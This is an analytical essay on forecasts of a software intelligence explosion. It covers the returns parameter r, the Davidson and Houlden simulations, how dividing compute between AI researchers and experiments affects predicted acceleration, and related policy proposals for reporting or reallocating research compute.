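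Eth and Davidson make the case for an explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress would jump to a faster pace. It is harder to predict what happens after the jump, because each improvement adds researchers but leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that models of this case often describe a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers need less compute to run but do not become more intelligent. Ord treats such a model as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence.

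### What the returns parameter measures

Forecasters use the returns parameter r to combine two opposing effects, more researchers and ideas getting harder to find. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Software here means the research labour that a given set of chips can supply, so an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI counts as one doubling.

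Suppose AI researchers need a year to do as much research as everyone before them, which doubles the total. If r is 1, software also doubles in that year, and the same chips then supply twice as much labour. Doubling the total again requires twice as much research, but the workforce is twice as large, so the second doubling also takes a year. If r is 2, software doubles twice in the first year, which makes the workforce four times as large. The second doubling then takes six months and the third takes three. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4 times, and the second doubling takes 17 months.

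### The simulation by Davidson and Houlden

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this case in 2025 for Forethought. They combine labour and experiment compute with the Cobb-Douglas formula, hold experiment compute constant, and let labour grow in proportion to software. Each doubling of software then takes longer or shorter than the last by the factor

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad p = \lambda\alpha, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

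where α is the labour weight, λ is the penalty for parallel work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their median values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25, which give a p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes 3.4% less time than the one before. At an r of 3.6, the top of their range, it takes 14% less time, and at 0.4, the bottom, 37% more.

The simulation begins when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. After a penalty for parallel work, the extra copies make research 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of 15 times. Other methods, mostly surveys of researchers, gave speedups of 5 to 28 times for similar systems. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements. They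 assume that software had been doubling every three months, so at the median it doubles every 11 days after the speedup.

The simulation doesn't track how many chips the AI researchers use. It implicitly keeps the split of research compute between AI researchers and experiments constant, which is the best policy under Cobb-Douglas once AI does all the research. With a labour weight of 0.5, the best split is half to each.

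Davidson and Houlden also set a limit on how good software can become. They guess that training the first fully automated researchers would take 10^28 FLOP, about 10,000 times what they estimate a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Data and algorithms better than the brain's could save much more compute. In total, they estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 powers of ten away, which they call "a massive remaining uncertainty". In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

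They then drew the parameters at random many times, and r was above one in about 58% of the draws, so they give a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. They measure the results in years of recent AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to growing compute. Software alone therefore has to improve by six years' worth to produce three years of progress.

| | 3 years of progress in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
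|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Initial speed-up stays constant | 60% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

The second row is calculated from the range of initial speed-ups, with no feedback and no limit. Over a year, it gives almost the same answers as the simulation. The forecast that AI will probably make three years of progress in one therefore depends almost entirely on the initial speed-up. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods, and roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months.

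In the median case, r drops below one after about five months, a sixth of the way to the limit. By then, progress has accelerated to only about 1.3 times its pace just after the jump.

### How the estimate of r reaches 1.2

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's work on computer vision. There, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

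| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods such as fine-tuning improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

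The final r is so close to one that a single guess can determine whether it exceeds one. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With everything else unchanged, the final r is about 1.0 with the lower figure and 1.5 with the higher one.

The adjustment for experiment compute matters most for the division of chips. In the past, companies added researchers and experiment chips together, so some of the progress came from the chips. If the labour weight is 0.5 and both inputs grew equally fast, half of the measured r should be taken off when experiment compute stops growing. Davidson and Houlden take off only a quarter. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies couldn't run more of them over time because the runs grew too. Taking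 off half would give a final r of 0.8, and taking off nothing would give 1.6. Whether r is above 1, and so whether progress is forecast to speed up, therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ over the same question.

### Whether experiments get cheaper too

The simulation assumes that better software does not benefit experiments. This is probably too strict, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, as Davidson has argued.

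Scarce experiment compute may not stop an explosion, because the ideas researchers find this month may make the same chips more productive next month, even if extra labour would add little now. A production function is static, so its substitution parameter ρ describes only how well labour can replace compute at a single moment. Modelling an explosion also requires a growth equation in which new ideas can improve both labour and compute over time.

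Suppose that each doubling of software doubles research labour v times and the number of useful experiments u times. With Cobb-Douglas, the growth rate of software is then proportional to

$$S^{\,\lambda[\alpha v + (1-\alpha)u] - \beta}$$

and progress accelerates if λ[αv + (1 − α)u] is greater than β. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives r. With the median values from the simulation:

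| Labour doublings per software doubling (v) | Experiment doublings per software doubling (u) | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first row is the Davidson and Houlden model. The other rows show only the direction of the effect, because Davidson and Houlden chose their values assuming that u is zero. Experiments that need less compute can still raise r as much as any of their adjustments.

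The value of ρ can still matter in the growth equation, because a CES formula can replace Cobb-Douglas inside it. Suppose u is zero and labour starts with a weight of 0.5. With a ρ of −0.155, progress stops accelerating once software is about nine times as good as at the start, and with a ρ of −0.4, once it is 2.3 times as good. Whitfill and Wu describe this outcome, in which a lack of research compute ends the acceleration. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labour, the ratio of experiments to labour stays constant and ρ has no effect. In the cases between, the input that improves more slowly limits the rate of progress, and acceleration lasts only if both improve fast enough.

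Experiments will probably become more compute-efficient more slowly than AI researchers will, because many experiments are training runs, while AI researchers use chips to generate text. A method that reduces the compute needed to generate text may not make training more efficient. If only near-frontier experiments count, u is zero however good the software gets.

### The time it takes to retrain

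Many new algorithms help only after the company has trained a new model with them. If software efficiency doubles every 11 days, a training run of several months delays the whole loop. The company can avoid this by using some of its software gains to shorten training. After a twofold gain, it can train a model as good as the previous one in half the time, instead of training a better model with twice the effective compute.

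Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of their simulation where training runs must halve in length each time the pace of software progress doubles. In cases where progress accelerates, software doubles five times, as a rough median, before the pace doubles once. In the variant it takes six doublings, because one is used to halve the length of the run. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten years. When progress slows, the company can let its training runs get longer again and put the gains back into capability.

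An earlier note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concludes that retraining wouldn't stop the acceleration, but its spreadsheet model gives longer delays. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other parameters are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long. The note's simpler theoretical analysis predicts less delay because it assumes that training runs have become very short when the explosion begins.

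The length of the first run depends partly on how a company splits its compute, since it can also shorten a run by moving chips from experiments to training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 runs could have finished within days on all its chips, but its experiments would have had to stop in the meantime.

Ord doubts that runs can keep getting shorter for long. If each trip around the feedback loop takes half as long as the last, starting at two years, infinitely many trips fit into four years and progress is mathematically infinite. If a trip can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and progress stays finite however much each trip adds. Progress can still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers the default outcome for an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the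 limit when research output is very high.

### Starting before full automation

The main simulation begins with a sudden jump, but AI is taking over research gradually, and each generation of AI systems uses up some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran another variant that starts earlier, when AI adds only 10% to the pace of software progress. The boost then grows steadily over five years to its full value, between 2 and 32 times. Compute grows about 4,000-fold over the same five years, and the stock of chips is fixed only after that.

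In this variant the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, about the same as before, but the chance of ten years rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to more favourable inputs. Because the variant simulates the progress made before full automation, they no longer subtract it in advance, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit three powers of ten further away. The higher figure therefore isn't good evidence that gradual automation produces a bigger explosion, but the forecast also doesn't shrink when weaker AI systems use up the easy gains first.

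### Estimates on both sides of one

Several researchers have estimated r from past progress by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research workforce. Tadepalli collects these estimates and adds one:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
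| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli argues that the relevant measure is the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can have. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three slower estimates based on training gives 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. These two rates give an r of 1.07.

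Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which happens in 85% of simulations. Both conditions hold in 49%, which Tadepalli declines to call a probability. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

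Even 1.07 may be too high, because the model leaves out experiment compute, which was also growing. Cunningham and colleagues include it. They put algorithmic progress at threefold a year and assume that total research inputs, including chips, also grew threefold. Doubling every input would then double algorithmic efficiency. With a labour weight of 0.5, doubling labour alone would give half a doubling. On their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth one to two doublings of AI labour, so r would be between 0.5 and 1. This range leaves out the savings from running each AI researcher on less compute, which would raise r.

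They also compare recent productivity gains with their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is 15% more research output per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. The company's models had by then gained 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is increasing.

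The most serious sceptical argument may be that some algorithms work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping until the company has more training compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r, which the article accepts "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving the 2025 estimate's median of 1.2 gives 0.6, but this involves some double counting because that estimate already includes a large deduction for fixed hardware. Companies may also have found large-scale algorithms because they were scaling up, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones.

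The same article argues that a shortage of data would slow progress less. Once AI systems surpass human experts, companies can no longer improve training data by paying people to write better examples, and new algorithms lack the millions of human-written explanations that today's models learned from. Each step might then take 50% longer, but if each step would otherwise have been shorter than the one before, that would still be true.

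The best evidence for an explosion is the earlier estimate of r for language models, because its whole range is above one and these are the systems companies would be improving. When Davidson and Houlden counted only the savings from copies that take less compute to run, with no credit for more capable models, they still got an r of 1 to 2. Experiments that need less compute would raise r further. Assuming a fixed stock of chips is also conservative, since the leading companies are still adding chips quickly. Based on such evidence, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to start preparing now.

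The estimate of 1.89 for language models comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

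## How much the split changes the predicted acceleration

The published models divide compute in very different ways, and one of them doesn't divide it at all.

| Model | Uses of compute it separates | Allocation rule | Automation share as AI takes over research | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Largest training run, experiments, AI researchers, goods and services | Shares that climb after a "wake-up" and stop at ceilings | Rises to 10% to 20% of world compute, then stays there | Tasks AI can't do yet, then experiment compute |
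| *GATE* | Training, running AI workers across the economy | A planner's choice for each year | Absent, because AI does no research directly | Chip supply and tasks AI can't do yet |
| Dean's forecast for AI 2027 | Training, synthetic data, experiments, AI researchers, customers, monitoring | A hand-written schedule | Rises from 1% to 6% of the company's compute, then stays there | Experiment compute |
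| AI Futures Model | Training, experiments, AI coders | Constant percentages | Constant | Experiment compute, then research taste |
| METR's simpler model | None | None | Absent | Human labour on the remaining tasks |
| Forethought's simulation of full automation | AI researchers and experiments | An implicit constant split of fixed chips | Constant | Harder ideas, then a limit on software efficiency |
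| Tadepalli's model | Only the chips that run AI researchers | The best division among research tasks | Absent | The slower of efficiency and capability growth |

As automation rises, none of these rules lowers the share of all compute that runs AI researchers. In the worked model, the best share falls after full automation if labour and experiments are complements. Most of the models therefore probably have the split wrong at some point in their forecasts. Whether this matters depends on how much research a company loses by dividing its chips badly.

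### What a wrong split costs

Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research labour, and that the best split gives 25% of research compute to AI researchers and 75% to experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas, that best share corresponds to a labour weight of 0.25. With a ρ of −1, it corresponds to a coefficient of 0.1 on labour, because the best ratio of automation to experiment compute is then the square root of 0.1/0.9, or one third. If the company actually gives AI researchers a share s, its research output is proportional to

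$$s^{0.25}(1-s)^{0.75} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left[\frac{0.1}{s} + \frac{0.9}{1-s}\right]^{-1}$$

for the two cases. The resulting losses are illustrations, since nobody outside the companies knows the best share or the value of ρ. The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's median ρ, with the labour coefficient again chosen to make 25% the best share.

| Share of research compute for AI researchers | Output lost, Cobb-Douglas | Output lost, ρ = −0.155 | Output lost, ρ = −1 |
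|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 55% | 85% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | 46% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 12% | 14% | 20% |

At any share between 15% and 40%, the company loses less than a tenth of its output, even with strong complements. Near the best split, moving a few chips in either direction changes output very little. The loss becomes serious only when the share is several times too large or too small.

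Giving AI researchers too much compute is safer than giving them too little. A company that gives them half its research compute can still run half the experiments it could run with all of it, and it has more labour than it needs, so it loses at most half its output. The loss from having too few AI researchers has no such limit. The difference is largest if labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests. A 5% share for AI researchers would then reduce output by 80% from its maximum, and a 50% share would reduce it by a third.

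A poor split also reduces output less while people still do most of the research. With a labour weight of 0.25 and a quarter of tasks automated, the best automation share is about 8%. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that used only 1% would lose about 7% of its output. The loss is small because AI systems supply only a small part of the labour, and labour is only a small part of research. OpenAI may have been in roughly this position before it expanded its coding agents in 2026. If it had stayed at 1% until full automation, the loss would have grown to 45%.

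These losses are small next to the acceleration that some forecasters expect. Alongside the compute schedule in the AI 2027 scenario, Dean lists a multiplier for how much AI systems speed up AI research, which rises from 4 in the first quarter of 2027 to 2,000 in the last. Even if research output rose in proportion to the experiment share, which goes from 14% to 35%, the new split would account for a factor of 2.5 in this 500-fold increase. The rest comes from the assumption that the AI researchers become vastly better.

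### From lost output to later dates

If the company has a fixed stock of chips and always loses a fraction x of the research output it could have had at the same level of software, each improvement takes 1/(1 − x) times as long. A 5% automation share therefore lengthens the whole timeline by a factor of about 1.25 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.84 with a ρ of −1. A two-year takeoff would instead last 2.5 years in the first case and about 3.7 years in the second.

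These factors assume progress is proportional to research output. With the penalty for parallel work in Forethought's simulation, the two stretch factors fall to 1.14 and 1.44.

As in the AI Futures Model, the stretch doesn't change whether progress accelerates. This is also true in Tadepalli's model, where the number of chips running AI researchers appears in neither of the two conditions for a software intelligence explosion.

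In practice the loss may not stay constant. If a company starts at its best share of 25% and keeps it until AI researchers need only a hundredth as much compute to run, it loses nothing under Cobb-Douglas, 3% of its output with a ρ of −0.155 and 20% with a ρ of −1, compared with using the best shares calculated earlier. The AI Futures Model's constant shares are therefore a fairly harmless simplification at its median ρ, but a worse one if experiments are a much tighter bottleneck than that median implies.

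A bad split delays progress less when the supply of chips is growing. When AI systems do all the research labour, reaching a given milestone takes a certain number of chip-years, and a bad split wastes a fraction of them. With a constant stock of chips, making up the waste lengthens the wait in proportion, but a growing stock provides far more chip-years each year than the year before, so the company catches up sooner.

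The difference is large over long periods. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At that rate, the same two losses have these effects on a milestone that the company would otherwise reach in one year or in five:

| Output lost | Supply of chips | One-year milestone arrives after | Five-year milestone arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fixed | 1.25 years | 6.3 years |
| 20% | Growing 2.6-fold a year | 1.15 years | 5.2 years |
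| 46% | Fixed | 1.84 years | 9.2 years |
| 46% | Growing 2.6-fold a year | 1.4 years | 5.6 years |

If the chip stock keeps growing, the delay levels off at the time the stock takes to grow enough to make up for the loss, about three months for a 20% loss and eight months for a 46% loss. The real delay is probably shorter, because new chips also allow larger training runs, which improve the models however the research budget is divided. The split therefore matters least in forecasts of the next several years and most in a software intelligence explosion, where the chip stock is assumed to be fixed and the whole event may last a year or less.

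### A forecast without a split

Thomas Kwa's simplified model for METR, from February 2026, is a useful test because it produces dates without dividing compute. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the number of parameters from 33 to eight, and built it in about 15 hours. The model consists of two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E]\big)$$

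S, f and β have their usual meanings. L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set the returns to each. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that.

The same C appears in both equations, as experiment compute in the first and training compute in the second. Automation compute appears in neither, because nobody in this model waits for an AI system.

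The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most runs have increased research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000 and software efficiency by a factor of at least 1,000, even though the model leaves out full automation and superhuman research taste. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results still hold when the model is considerably simplified.

In the sensitivity analysis, varying the labour weight, α/(α + ζ), from 0.12 to 0.35 had a modest effect on the date of 99% automation. A high β and a low v delayed it most, but either one alone pushed the date into the second half of the 2030s only at extreme values. With a β of 0.9, for example, the date was still 2034.

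Kwa attributes the small effect of the labour weight to fast growth in both inputs, as automation multiplies labour and chip purchases multiply compute. A rough calculation supports this. In Kwa's inputs, human labour doubles each year until 2029. If the automated fraction rises from 40% to 60% in a year, labour on each remaining task grows threefold, while compute grows 2.6-fold. Because these growth rates are similar, the labour weight makes little difference. If α and ζ add up to one, research output grows 2.65-fold with a labour weight of 0.12 and 2.73-fold with a weight of 0.35.

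Changing the labour weight doesn't move any chips, so it shows little about the effect of the split itself. The model's predictions are also the same whether a company has always divided its chips well or badly, as long as the shares stay constant. If experiments always received 60% of compute, research output would be lower by the same factor every year, but that factor is already included in the starting pace, which Kwa sets to match the observed fivefold annual growth in software efficiency.

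Changing the split would change the predicted acceleration, possibly by a lot. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, ζ is about 0.7. If a company halved its experiment share and used those chips to serve customers, research output would fall by 38%, and software would improve about 2.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. But in this model, running too few AI researchers would not slow research, which can't be right.

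The model suggests that the split would matter most in runs with early automation. Compute per human or AI coder declines in an average run. By 2030 it is far below today's level in runs with early automation, but about the same in runs that reach 99% automation around 2035. In these slower runs, the ratio of labour to compute never changes enough for ρ to make much difference, so a fixed split would work well. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas assumption is least safe in the fast runs, as Kwa acknowledges. METR's result is good evidence that forecasters can get reasonable dates for the early 2030s without modelling the split, but weak evidence that companies can ignore it.

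### Ten times less compute

A 2026 analysis used a modified AI Futures Model to estimate how much slower the takeoff would be if a company had a tenth of the compute. It counted experiments, AI researchers and final training runs as R&D compute and cut each tenfold. It compared the result with a company that froze its compute at the same moment without cutting it.

The usual formula, training compute times software efficiency, handles such a cut badly. If the modeller cuts all the training compute the company has ever used, its best model becomes ten times worse overnight, although the company still has that model and can keep improving it. If the modeller leaves past training alone, the formula applies each new algorithm to old training runs for free, and progress slows by only about half. The analysis therefore lets a new algorithm improve only the training that comes after it:

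$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

E is effective compute, T is the training compute the company uses per year and S is software efficiency. Progress is the growth rate of E, which is TS/E, so a tenfold cut to T immediately reduces progress tenfold.

The rate then partly recovers. Software keeps improving, so each unit of new training is worth more, while E, the total built up so far, grows slowly. E's growth rate therefore rises until it matches software's. Software grows more slowly than before because the company runs fewer experiments and AI researchers, but its growth rate falls by less than a factor of ten.

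How far the rate recovers depends on two numbers. Let k be the factor by which research output falls, and let N be the final slowdown. When two companies have the same effective compute, the one with a tenth of the training compute must have 10/N times as much software efficiency. Its researchers have therefore used up more of the easy ideas, and the slowdown satisfies

$$N = k\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \left(k \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

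If ideas barely get harder to find, a tenfold compute cut slows progress by about the same factor as it lowers research output. If they get harder very quickly, better software can't make up for the lost training compute, and progress stays ten times slower. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute has an exponent of 0.65 and is nearly the only bottleneck during takeoff, so the cut lowers research output about 4.5-fold. With Lifland's December 2025 value of 0.315 for β, the formula gives a 5.4-fold slowdown.

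Full simulations gave similar results, with progress about six times slower in the median case and an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. With the parameters at their medians, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6 depending on when the cut came. Across the simulations, it was about 5 for a cut two years before the Automated Coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current pace of software progress, followed by how strongly that pace responds to experiment compute, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers.

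The estimate is probably a little low because it treats all training as one continuous run. A company that needs a new architecture has to restart training from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips.

The analysis keeps the split constant, but its equations imply that a tenfold cut to training compute alone would slow progress about 1.7-fold, and a tenfold cut to experiment compute alone would slow it about 3.1-fold. Compute for AI coders matters much less at this stage.

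The same equations give a best training share without any deadline. The long-run growth rate is proportional to

$$\left(X^{0.65} \times T^{\,0.315}\right)^{1/1.315}$$

where X is experiment compute. Leaving AI coders aside, the company grows fastest with about a third of its chips in training and two thirds in experiments. If it put only 7% into training, which is the share that final runs took at OpenAI in 2024, it would progress 19% more slowly. At 50% it would lose about 4%. As with AI researchers, the penalty is small over a wide range and grows quickly at very low shares.

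The total amount of compute matters far more than these errors. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's December 2025 parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and the rest of the takeoff lasts well over five years. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year later than in the baseline, and the rest of the takeoff lasts four years. Forecasters who want better dates should therefore improve their estimates of chip supply before they refine the rule for dividing the chips.

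### The labour weight and the strength of the loop

The best split is evidence about whether progress will accelerate, even if missing it would slow progress only slightly. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labour weight determines both the best split after full automation and the returns parameter r in Forethought's simulation. With that simulation's other values at their medians, progress accelerates if the labour weight is above about 0.42. A weight of 0.5 gives an r of 1.2, so progress accelerates, while a weight of 0.25 gives an r of 0.6, so it slows down. If fully automated companies found that they did best using a quarter of their research compute to run AI researchers, that would therefore be evidence against a software intelligence explosion. The evidence would be weaker if experiments also needed less compute as algorithms improved.

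The gap between those two cases is much larger than any loss from a poor split. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of its central estimates, and nothing else slowed progress. With an r of 0.6 and a fixed supply of chips, the pace would decline after the initial jump.

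For this reason the same article suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a series of annual budgets would be hard to interpret, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't and no standard price index covers the combination. They therefore propose that companies publish their own index along with their total spending.

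Data on spending shares alone would not settle the question. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. But that model leaves out experiments, so it can't show how much uncertainty better data on the labour weight would remove.

### Moving compute out of automated research

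The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed a policy whose effect depends on how strongly research responds to the split. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold agreed in advance, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building applications, safety work or defences against misuse. IFP doesn't think this is justified yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines first, including plans that would keep the companies commercially viable. It also asks companies to publish how much compute they use for each stage of training, other R&D and customers, but opposes a legal mandate for this. In the illustrative company, where research is fastest with 25% of research chips running AI researchers, moving a fifth of all research chips from AI researchers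 to customers would cut research output by 33% under Cobb-Douglas and by 50% with a ρ of −1. Taking the same number of chips from experiments would cut it by 21% in either case. A rule aimed at AI researchers would therefore slow research more per chip moved, at least near full automation. But if the company's chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a single move of this size would delay later milestones by only about five to nine months. For a longer delay, the company would have to keep reducing the share or accept a cap on the number of chips it uses for research.
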